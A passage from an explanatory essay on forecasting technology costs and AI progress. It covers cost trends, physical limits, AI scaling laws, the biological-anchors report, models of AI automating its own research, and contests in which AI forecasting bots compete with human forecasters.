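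But the model is compatible with both laws, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The cost follows Wright's law if engineers' attempts keep pace with cumulative production, and Moore's law if attempts grow exponentially regardless of production. The model also unrealistically assumes that engineers try changes at random and learn nothing from earlier failures.

#### Testing the model

The most direct test would compare engineers' charts of how each technology's components depend on one another with that technology's cost history. Such charts are expensive to make, and few are public. In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) used patents instead. They took the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 fields of technology and counted uses of six words, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", that often signal problems between components.

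Fields with fewer of these words per 100,000 had generally improved faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and a correlation that strong would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002). The inverse count accounts for about 31% of the variation in the rate. Aircraft and power transmission had some of the highest counts, and CT scanners had the lowest.

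This supports the idea that complexity slows progress, but the word count is a crude measure. Chemical formulas distorted it so badly for genome sequencing that Basnet and Magee left that field out. They also compared the count with past improvement, so they did not test whether it could forecast. The count leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained, so it would probably be most useful for a technology that has no cost record yet.

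*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) extends the theory to include the effect of size. Some devices work better when made smaller and others when made larger, and the strength of this effect should also influence how fast they improve. The paper compares integrated circuits with combustion engines and finds a difference in the predicted direction, but notes that two technologies are too few for a rigorous test. One of its equations also has the same form as Farmer and Lafond's unexplained finding that fast-improving technologies are more volatile, and may explain it.

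### What physical limits add

Physical laws sometimes reveal a limit to a trend that can't be inferred from the trend itself. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces American coal power back to 1882. The first plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity, and average efficiency rose more than tenfold over the next 80 years. Someone who extended that trend from the early 1960s would have expected plants to be producing more energy by about 2000 than their coal contained, which conservation of energy rules out.

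Average efficiency in fact stayed at 32–34% for the next half-century. The plants' steam cycles had a theoretical limit of about 46%, which losses in boilers, turbines and other equipment reduced to about 32%. European and Japanese plants kept improving, so physics alone does not explain the plateau. American companies presumably found that making a plant more efficient would add more to construction costs than it would save on coal.

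The cost of coal power also cannot fall below the cost of the coal it burns, and the price of coal has gone up and down for more than a century without a long-term trend. This is one reason to expect the cost of solar power, which needs no fuel, to behave differently.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that the present type of computer chip could become at most about 200 times as energy-efficient as it was in 2023. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), energy efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. At that pace, chips would reach the limit in about 12 years.

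The estimate of the ceiling could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even if chips could become 2,000 times as efficient, the trend would end only about five years later. An error in the pace matters more. If efficiency doubled every three years instead, chips would take 23 years to reach the original ceiling.

Engineers may also get round a limit by changing the technology. Conventional chips use energy partly because they erase information, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for each bit erased. The 2016 paper *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* predicted that chips would reach this limit in 15 to 60 years, but it also described reversible computers, which erase nothing and could in principle avoid the limit.

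### Scaling laws for AI

AI researchers have something closer to the meteorologists' equations than most forecasters of technology do. A scaling law relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Researchers estimate the constants by training small models, then use the formula to predict the loss of a larger one.

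Loss is easier to predict than performance on a task because it averages over an enormous number of small predictions, while most tasks are all or nothing. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task. If its chance of success on each step rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. A forecaster who sees only the task scores will think the ability appeared suddenly, even though the model improved steadily.

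*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Results on the same task could also differ between studies. Performance on a test of common sense rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another. Some apparent failures may come from too little data. For example, one task seemed to have no trend only because the models tested were too similar. Still, a forecaster cannot assume that a new task will be predictable.

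Predictions are more reliable when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models with the same loss then have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and design. This helps a developer who is planning a larger version of a model. It is less useful to someone forecasting the next few generations, because developers keep changing the data.

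#### A worked extrapolation

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from training compute. Their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q by the same factor.

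Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark after training with 10²¹ operations, and a larger one scores 55% with 10²². The negative natural logarithm of the score, −log Q, falls from 0.916 to 0.598, so it is multiplied by 0.652. If each further tenfold increase in operations multiplies it by the same factor, it falls to 0.390 and then 0.254, which correspond to scores of 68% and 78%. Adding 15 points each time would give 70% and 85%.

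Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted this formula to small training runs for 12 benchmarks and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6. Predicting the loss first and then converting it into accuracy worked less well, because errors from both steps added up.

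These results are good, but they cover only a small increase in compute. Compute for the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), so a factor of 6.7 is about 16 months of growth. Apple's researchers also used the same model design throughout, whereas developers change their designs in practice.

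Forecasts can improve without better theory. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from many open models how scores change during training, without assuming a particular curve. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. It also worked on types of model that were not in its training data. As in weather forecasting, a learned method did well once researchers had enough past examples.

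### Predicting the best models

Forecasts about society usually depend on what the best models will do, but the developers of those models often disclose neither training compute nor training data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of forecasting the scores of leading models, some starting from training compute and others from release date.

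Two of the six predicted the score directly. The others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a score combining several benchmarks or an Elo rating from a website where people choose the better of two answers. The researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then used the earlier groups to predict each later one. The typical errors for leading models, in percentage points, were:

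| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used only the calendar and past scores, even though compute is a cause of progress and the date is not. The date stands in for everything that improves over time, including algorithms, while compute captures only one cause. When the researchers predicted scores for all the models instead of just the leaders, compute did better than the date, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6. A small model released today may be weaker than a large one from last year, and a forecast based on the date alone misses this difference.

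The test provides little evidence about long-range forecasts, because few models lead the field at any time and some of the test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues reported wide ranges for their own predictions. Their best guess was that AI agents would match human experts on a set of AI research tasks around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

They also warned that their method did not account for the extra computing power that reasoning models use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In that study, AI judges compared pairs of models' answers to tests that models had already mastered, and researchers used the comparisons to predict abilities on harder tests six months ahead. The method generally worked, but it badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning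 models in early 2025.

A scaling law for training would not have predicted that change either, because it has no term for the computing power a model uses when it answers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that a simple S-shaped curve described the best scores at each level of training compute about as well as a more flexible curve, at least on a test of graduate-level science. This result is evidence about the curve's shape, but a new way of using compute can move the whole curve.

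### Biological anchors

The best-known causal forecast of AI is the report on "biological anchors" that Cotra wrote in 2020. It tried to predict when developers could train an AI system that would transform the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from 2026, describes the method:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, called anchors. One was based on the human brain, and another on all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations.
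2. Give each anchor a weight according to how plausible it is.
3. Project how much compute developers will be able to afford, from their spending and the price of computing.
4. Project how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount needed.
5. Find the date when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The central forecast was in the 2050s. No one can score it until such a system exists, but some of its inputs can already be compared with later data. The forecasts of spending and of computing per dollar were fairly accurate. The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while the research group Epoch AI later estimated about 200%, or threefold.

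Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures imply that it grew 10.7-fold. If developers in 2020 needed a trillion times more effective compute, reaching that level would take 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Correcting only Cotra's figure for algorithms would reduce the 22 years to about 13. By comparison, a tenfold error in the amount of compute required would change the date by less than two years at either rate.

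The growth rates influenced the date more than the strange anchors did, though critics of the report spent a lot of time on the anchors. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, then lowered it because she thought progress might be slower on a less clearly defined goal. She said she had spent less time on this input than on the others. Astral Codex Ten argues that the image task was too easy to be representative, since researchers had already found most of the large improvements.

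John Crox, who reviewed a later version of the model in 2025, put Epoch AI's figures into it and got a date of 2030. That date agrees with other recent forecasts, but the agreement does not test the model, because those forecasts have not come true yet and many of them use the same data. The corrected input is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixfold a year. At sixfold, the trillionfold increase would take about nine years.

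The report is still a useful example of what a causal forecast can do. Because Cotra wrote down each assumption separately, others could find the faulty one and replace it, which they could not have done with a survey answer of "around 2050". But separate inputs also give a forecaster more chances to be wrong. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, criticised the report for using single values instead of ranges for important growth rates.

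### When AI does the research

Some newer forecasting models include a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting systems speed it up further. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made influential forecasts of this kind. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group's researchers guessed that serious self-improvement would begin when AI could do tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months, although METR's time horizons may not measure this threshold directly.

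In the simplest models, what happens next depends on the returns to research effort, r. This is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the research done each month. Each new doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, five doublings, or a 32-fold improvement, take:

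| Returns to research effort (r) | Time for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.9 years |
| 1.0 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 3.3 years |

If r is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than AI can add researchers, and progress slows, whereas progress accelerates if r is above 1. A modest error in r can therefore change whether a model predicts a slowdown or an acceleration, as well as the date it predicts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an acceleration, but it relies on limited data and simplified models.

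It is hard to estimate r from recent progress. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but a one-off gain from better research tools could double the pace even if r were below 1. Progress would then slow again. To tell whether r is above 1, a forecaster would need to watch how the pace responds to several successive improvements in AI.

#### The shortage that could stop the loop

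The main criticism of these models is that researchers also need computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers would make little progress if they had to share one computer. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this constraint with a quantity σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace computing power with more thinking.

If compute and labour start out equally important and the supply of chips stays fixed, an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise research output by at most

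- 2 times, if σ = 0.5
- 16 times, if σ = 0.8
- any amount, if σ is 1 or more.

These figures follow from the standard formula economists use for such substitutions. They show why two people who agree about how fast AI is improving can disagree completely about what will happen when it automates research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the available data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether it grows that fast, and it might not, because researchers can test some ideas on small models.

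*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) looks at a different obstacle, the research tasks that only people can do. Its model treats tasks as complements, so progress on the easy ones cannot make up for delays on the hard ones. One parameter describes how much more AI research each chip can support as technology improves, and another describes how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks. Other models often combine these two kinds of progress, but in this one, more efficient AI labour and more capable AI labour can have different effects. The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments.

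In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues call for independent tests of models like these, comparable to the scrutiny climate models receive. They want outsiders to challenge the main assumptions, vary the inputs and compare the predictions with events. Testing the models against past data can provide little of this scrutiny so far, because there is no past period in which AI did most AI research.

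### Start from the task or from the trend?

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that when AI cannot yet do a task, forecasters should reason from the task's difficulty, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero has no trend to extend. The human brain shows that the task is possible and gives some idea of the resources it might take.

He estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over roughly a billion seconds, or 30 years, this adds up to 10²⁴ operations, which developers had already exceeded when he wrote. They could also match the amount of data a person takes in for most tasks. He concluded that they lacked an algorithm as good as the brain's.

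To estimate when they might find one, Erdil used the computation done during evolution, at most 10⁴⁵ operations, as an upper limit on the search. He supposed developers had already used as many as 10³⁰ and assumed the amount needed was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude in between. If they increased the total a thousandfold by 2030, they would cover three of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, giving a 20% chance of success. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the argument, then said the true chance should be considerably higher because developers would not have to copy evolution's method.

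The result depends heavily on the range. If the search could take at most 10³⁵ operations, the same calculation would give 60%. Erdil's method shows that a short timeline is possible even when current systems cannot do a task at all, but it is little help in estimating how likely one is.

His historical examples are more persuasive. In 2013 Frey and Osborne, who studied which jobs computers might take over, assumed that programmers would have to write rules for every situation. A few years later, a popular book described AI as a machine for making cheap predictions. A 2016 table of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics and image generation. In each case people expected future AI to be an extension of the AI they already had.

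Most of these examples, though, are failures of analogy rather than of measured trends. None involved extrapolating past scores and finding that the trend didn't continue. Erdil himself thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do to some extent.

The case for extrapolation rests on how regular AI progress has been. Genewein and colleagues report roughly steady exponential growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency over the past decade. Astral Codex Ten counts only two clear changes of pace in the main trends, one in training compute around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. A trend also includes the effects of causes that nobody has identified, which a causal model leaves out. Cotra's report had the right structure, but one poor input still moved its forecast date by about a decade.

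Extrapolating a trend is hard to beat for predicting what next year's best model will score on a test where current models get 40%. But predicting when AI will do a job it now fails at completely requires reasoning about the job.

### What happens if investment changes?

A chart of AI ability against time has no term for money, so it cannot show what would happen if developers spent less. A causal account can at least give a first answer. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of effective compute into three yearly factors:

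1.5 (better hardware) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25

If all three continued for five years, effective compute would grow about 180,000-fold. If investment stayed at today's level and the other two continued, it would grow about 1,800-fold.

A forecaster can also use this breakdown to estimate when the trend might end. If investment keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will grow almost a hundredfold in five years. Developers who spent $300 billion this year would have to spend about $29 trillion five years from now, which is close to the annual output of the United States. The growth of investment must therefore slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy much larger. A forecaster could not have predicted this slowdown from the past ten years of data.

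The weak point is the assumption that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year on a flat budget. If researchers find better algorithms by running ever larger experiments, a slowdown in spending would slow their work, and the estimate of 1,800-fold would be too high. To separate the effects of experience and time on the cost of weapons, Lafond and colleagues studied a war in which production soared and then collapsed. In AI, spending, computing power and algorithms have all risen together, so forecasters have little evidence of how one would change if the others stayed flat.

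## Would more computing power make technology forecasts more accurate?

A faster computer helps a forecaster who knows the right equations and has measured the starting conditions but can't finish the calculation in time. Meteorologists were in that position for much of the twentieth century. People who forecast technology costs rarely need more computing power, because they can estimate the drift, or average rate of change, from two prices with a pocket calculator.

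More computing power would also do little to improve the forecaster's error bars. Suppose she simulates random price paths, instead of using Farmer and Lafond's formula, to estimate the chance that solar modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. If her estimate is 5%, the random error from simulation would typically be 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 paths and 0.02 points with a million. Her choice of θ, the share of each year's shock that recurs in the next, matters more, and she can't determine the right value by simulating more paths.

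Forecasters have nevertheless found uses for a lot of computing power. They simulate whole energy systems, train small AI models to predict how a large one will perform, and have begun to have AI make forecasts.

### Simulating an energy system

The economic models behind much climate policy divide the world into regions and the future into periods. They list the technologies that could supply each region's energy, and many of the models search for the cheapest combination that meets demand. Way and colleagues found that these models badly underestimated the fall in solar costs in the 2010s.

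The limits that modellers placed on solar power's growth and cost were a bigger problem than slow computers. A more detailed map would only have applied those limits in more places. The Wright's law forecast, which did better, takes one line of arithmetic once someone has estimated future production.

Computing power can be a constraint when modellers include Wright's law in a search for the cheapest mix of technologies, because building a technology then makes it cheaper. Suppose gas power costs $50 a unit, while solar costs $100 until the industry has built enough to bring it down to $30. A program that tries to improve an all-gas plan through small changes will stop there, because each extra solar panel raises the total cost. Finding the cheaper solar plan requires a much wider search, which grows quickly with the number of technologies. Modellers can avoid this by fixing future costs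 in advance, but then they are assuming solar's future cost rather than forecasting it.

Simulating individual firms and investors is harder still because the model needs rules for how they all decide to invest, whereas a weather model uses the same physics in every grid box, however many it has. Researchers can use a fast computer to try thousands of rules and keep those that reproduce the past, but a great many rules will match a record of only 30 yearly prices.

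### Training small models to predict a large one

AI developers can run experiments that most technology forecasters cannot. Before an expensive training run, they can do this:

1. Choose the large model's design and training data.
2. Train several much smaller versions, each with more compute than the one before.
3. Fit a scaling law to their results.
4. Extend the curve to the compute planned for the large model.

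In March 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, its error in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, so this was a real forecast. It also predicted how many problems GPT-4 would solve on most of a coding test. The more recent benchmark predictions by Krajewski and colleagues at Apple covered a much smaller increase in compute.

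The price of such a forecast depends on how close the largest test run comes to the real one:

| Prediction | Compute of the largest test run, as a share of the full run | Its cost if the full run costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | 1/10,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-4's score on the coding test | 1/1,000 | $100,000 |
| Apple's benchmark scores | about 1/7 | $15 million |

A longer extrapolation might have worked for Apple too, so the last row may not show the least computing needed. With more computing, a developer who doubts the curve can measure another point further along it. At the limit, she trains the full model and no longer needs a forecast.

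The method has failed even for OpenAI, one of its best-known users. In one of the company's tests, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Performance also did not improve predictably on most of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined.

A developer can use small training runs to forecast only her next model, because the large model has to follow the same recipe as the small ones. Forecasting the models of 2032 this way would require small versions of designs that nobody has invented yet.

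#### Is there a cheaper way to learn what a model can do?

Testing small models more can sometimes replace training a large one. A weak model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who gives it 100 such tasks, once each, has a 91% chance of seeing no success and may conclude that the ability is absent. If she lets it try each task 100 times, she can expect about ten successes. That is enough to plot its success rate on a curve, so she will not be surprised when a larger model later completes 11% of the tasks.

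Running a weak model many times can help predict when a larger model will succeed at a task, but only if a forecaster can check thousands of answers with little effort and the weak model fails because it is unreliable. If the task requires an idea that the weak model cannot produce, every attempt will fail, and extra attempts will not show when a larger model might produce it. Nobody has found a general shortcut for those cases.

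### The cost of testing a finished model

Even after training a model, developers do not know everything it can do, because its scores depend on how much computing power they let it use on each task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They limited the number of tokens per attempt, counting everything the model read and wrote, including its reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed five million tokens, whereas testers commonly stop at 64,000. On FrontierMath, they raised the limit from one million to ten million.

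The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also added results from two cybersecurity tests that covered more models. They ran the five benchmarks under two conditions. In one, the model found out after each answer whether it was right and could try again, up to 999 times. In the other, it saw only a message that its answer had been saved.

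Larger budgets substantially improved scores on both of these benchmarks, as well as on a test of command-line work and the cybersecurity tests. Scores on other benchmarks improved less. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A forecaster who extends a series of scores measured at one small budget may therefore underestimate how fast the best models are improving.

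Some of these gains may not carry over to ordinary work. A model that can submit hundreds of answers and be told which one is right has an advantage that few workers have, although programmers get similar feedback from automatic tests. The mathematics results also come from only 12 problems.

Testing at this scale is expensive. If every attempt on the five main benchmarks had run to its limit, the experiment would have used about 330 billion tokens, or $330,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. The real figure was lower because many attempts could end early. But the experiment covered only six models, and a forecaster would want to repeat it for each new release.

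The gains also shrink eventually. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings to compare each system with itself at different budgets. Its baseline was making independent attempts and keeping the best. If one side makes ten times as many attempts as the other, it will have the best answer in ten cases out of 11. Those ten-to-one odds correspond to 400 Elo points, so each tenfold increase in attempts is worth 400 points.

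Every system kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank. Once a long session was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase, starting new sessions was a better use of tokens than continuing it. A tester who sees progress level off in one long session therefore may not have found the model's limit.

Costa argues that the computing budget should be recorded with any score, along with the benchmark's version, the instructions and the judge. A curve of score against budget is even more useful to a forecaster, because prices change. If the price of a token halves every year, the same money will buy eight times as many tokens in three years. The forecaster can read the effect on the score from the curve, and needs a trend only to predict how the curve will move from one model to the next.

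### AI systems that forecast

Computers can also make the forecasts themselves. A typical AI forecasting system, or bot, uses a language model to search the news, list arguments for and against each outcome, and estimate a probability. Many bots repeat this several times and combine the estimates.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared bots with its best human forecasters since 2024. In spring 2026 the contest worked like this:

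1. Bots answered 297 questions about events due within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.
2. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The organisers hid their answers from the bots.
3. The organisers chose the ten best bots by their results on the questions that the professionals had not answered.
4. They combined each team's answers, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scored the teams against each other.

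On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of p/q, where p is the probability the bots gave to what happened and q is the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 78%, the bots score −2.5.

The bots trailed the professionals by an average of 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time.

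There could still be a real difference behind the statistical tie in the summer, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the p-value, extends roughly six points in each direction. Judging by how much the spring scores varied, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions, rather than 99, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points. Individual bots also still trail the best people. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine.

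#### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won the cup before. The cup is an open contest with hundreds of entrants, and those whose predictions stay closest to the outcome for longest score the most points. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

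Luck also matters, because a few surprising outcomes can decide a short contest. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that Mantic, which came second, gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election about a 40% chance early on, when the consensus was roughly 30%. That difference would be worth about 29 points on one question on the scale Metaculus uses for its team comparison.

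ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. A program generates some of its questions from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

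The human predictions in this comparison are out of date. The institute last collected them from superforecasters in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with today's systems, though it planned a new round for autumn 2026. *The copier line* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the market questions. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore rank high on these questions by copying the price, so a high rank is weak evidence of independent judgement.

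Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes the claim of parity. The company sells human superforecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer. Its argument that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin" no longer fits the results from spring and summer, but its objection that the questions are all short-term is harder to dismiss.

AI systems do much worse when they have to think of the possible outcomes themselves. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day and asked AI agents 330 questions without supplying any answers to choose from. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, ranked the correct answer first 25% of the time. Many agents scored worse than they would have by making no predictions. GPT-5.5 gave 27% of its wrong final answers a probability of at least 50%.

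This is closer to what technology forecasters do. In 2010, a forecaster predicting what would power cars in 2030 would have had to list the candidates before giving each a probability.

#### More computing or a better model?

Metaculus runs its own bots with the same instructions but different language models, which helps separate some of the causes. In spring 2026, a bot using GPT-5.2 averaged 6.5 points against Metaculus's other bots, and 8.6 when the model reasoned for longer. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 6.2 and 8.9. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the gain of two or three points is a rough estimate.

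*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that the best available models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the gain from longer reasoning was equal to perhaps three months of progress in the underlying model. The five best bots in an autumn 2025 contest beat simple versions of themselves by five to 11 points. The bots' advantage came from scaffolding, the searches, checks and combining steps that developers build around a model, which the review estimates is worth about nine months of model progress.

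Prize winners in that contest made about 28 calls to a language model for each question, while other entrants made seven. The extra computing may have helped, but developers who made more calls may also have built better systems. The top 15 paid only about $1.40 a question. One person in Texas won the September cup after spending, by his own estimate, less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

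Adding more bots stops helping quickly. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Weak members explain part of this, but even equally good bots would reach a limit if they made the same mistakes. If n forecasters have errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical error of their average, compared with that of one forecaster, is

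√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error by 26% compared with a single forecast, and averaging a thousand reduces it by only 29%. Bots that use the same news and the same few models probably have highly correlated errors.

Whether extra computing helps also depends on how much relevant evidence is available. *Proof of Time* (2026) asked models to predict how scientists would later receive research, giving them only material from before a cutoff date. Most models became more accurate when they could take more steps to gather and check evidence. Search and other tools improved predictions about citations by about ten percentage points but made little difference on average to predictions about awards, presumably because the available documents contained few clues to what a committee would decide.

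Forecast accuracy therefore seems to depend most on the underlying model, then on the system around it, then on how long the model reasons. Computing power still matters, because companies use enormous amounts of it to train those models. But a forecaster with a fixed budget would usually gain more by switching to a newer model than by running an old one for longer.

#### From months to years

None of these contests tests forecasts over years, and success over a few months may not carry over to longer periods. In Farmer and Lafond's model, for a technology with 33 yearly changes on record, error in the estimated drift makes up 1% of the expected squared error four months ahead and 34% at 17 years, if yearly shocks are independent. A bot with the latest price and news can therefore do well at four months without a useful estimate of the long-run drift. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic,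 told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but nobody has tested this rigorously.

Hindcasts cannot easily show whether more computing power makes technology forecasts more accurate. A trend formula can forecast solar prices from 1990 using only earlier data, but the training data of a language model built in 2026 includes what happened next. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites evidence that telling models to pretend they don't know an outcome does not solve this problem. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1990, but there is far less of it, and the model would be much weaker than the systems they want to test. Waiting to score new forecasts doesn't work well either, because developers will have replaced the model long before a ten-year forecast can be scored.

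AI systems may be more useful to technology forecasters for answering many short-term questions cheaply. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, someone forecasting battery costs for 2040 could ask hundreds of questions about next year's factories, orders and metal prices, and use the answers to notice early when a trend is changing.

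A forecaster could have an AI system search archives for old price lists. If she has only five years of prices and the lists exist, finding them would probably improve her forecast more than any amount of extra reasoning about those five years.

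## What would stay uncertain with perfect data, theory and computing?

Even with a complete price record, the right model of how costs fall and unlimited computing power, a forecaster could be surprised by an invention nobody has thought of or a decision a government has yet to make. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that new knowledge, at least, is unpredictable in principle.

### Popper's argument

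Popper was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end. The blog post Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. In outline:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
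3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. It follows that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Historicists want exactly such a theory, so their project fails.

Step 1 is hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper's short defence of step 2 is that if knowledge grows, we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow. If an engineer could have explained in 1957 how the internet would work, that explanation would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper did not regard this as a proof, and in 1982 he published a longer argument that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If that argument is right, a faster computer would not make such predictions possible.

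Step 3 is stronger than the first two steps justify, since parts of history may not depend on new discoveries. Popper accepted that the argument rules out predicting events only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. He also wrote that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

### Can anyone predict a rate?

That exception seems to offer little to technology forecasters, because technology depends on new knowledge more than most subjects do. But a forecast that costs will fall by 10% a year does not describe any invention. In *The problem of future knowledge*, the philosopher Rescher (2012) accepts that we can predict that someone will make a discovery, but not what it will be, because anyone who could describe it in detail could make it now. He also points out that vaguer forecasts are safer. For example, someone who estimates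 that a tree is 25 feet high can be almost certain that it is between 15 and 35 feet.

Cost records are the best evidence that rates of progress are partly predictable. The errors in Farmer and Lafond's trend forecasts were about as large as their formula predicted, although the method uses no information about which inventions would lower costs. According to Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, though nobody at the start could have described the chips that followed.

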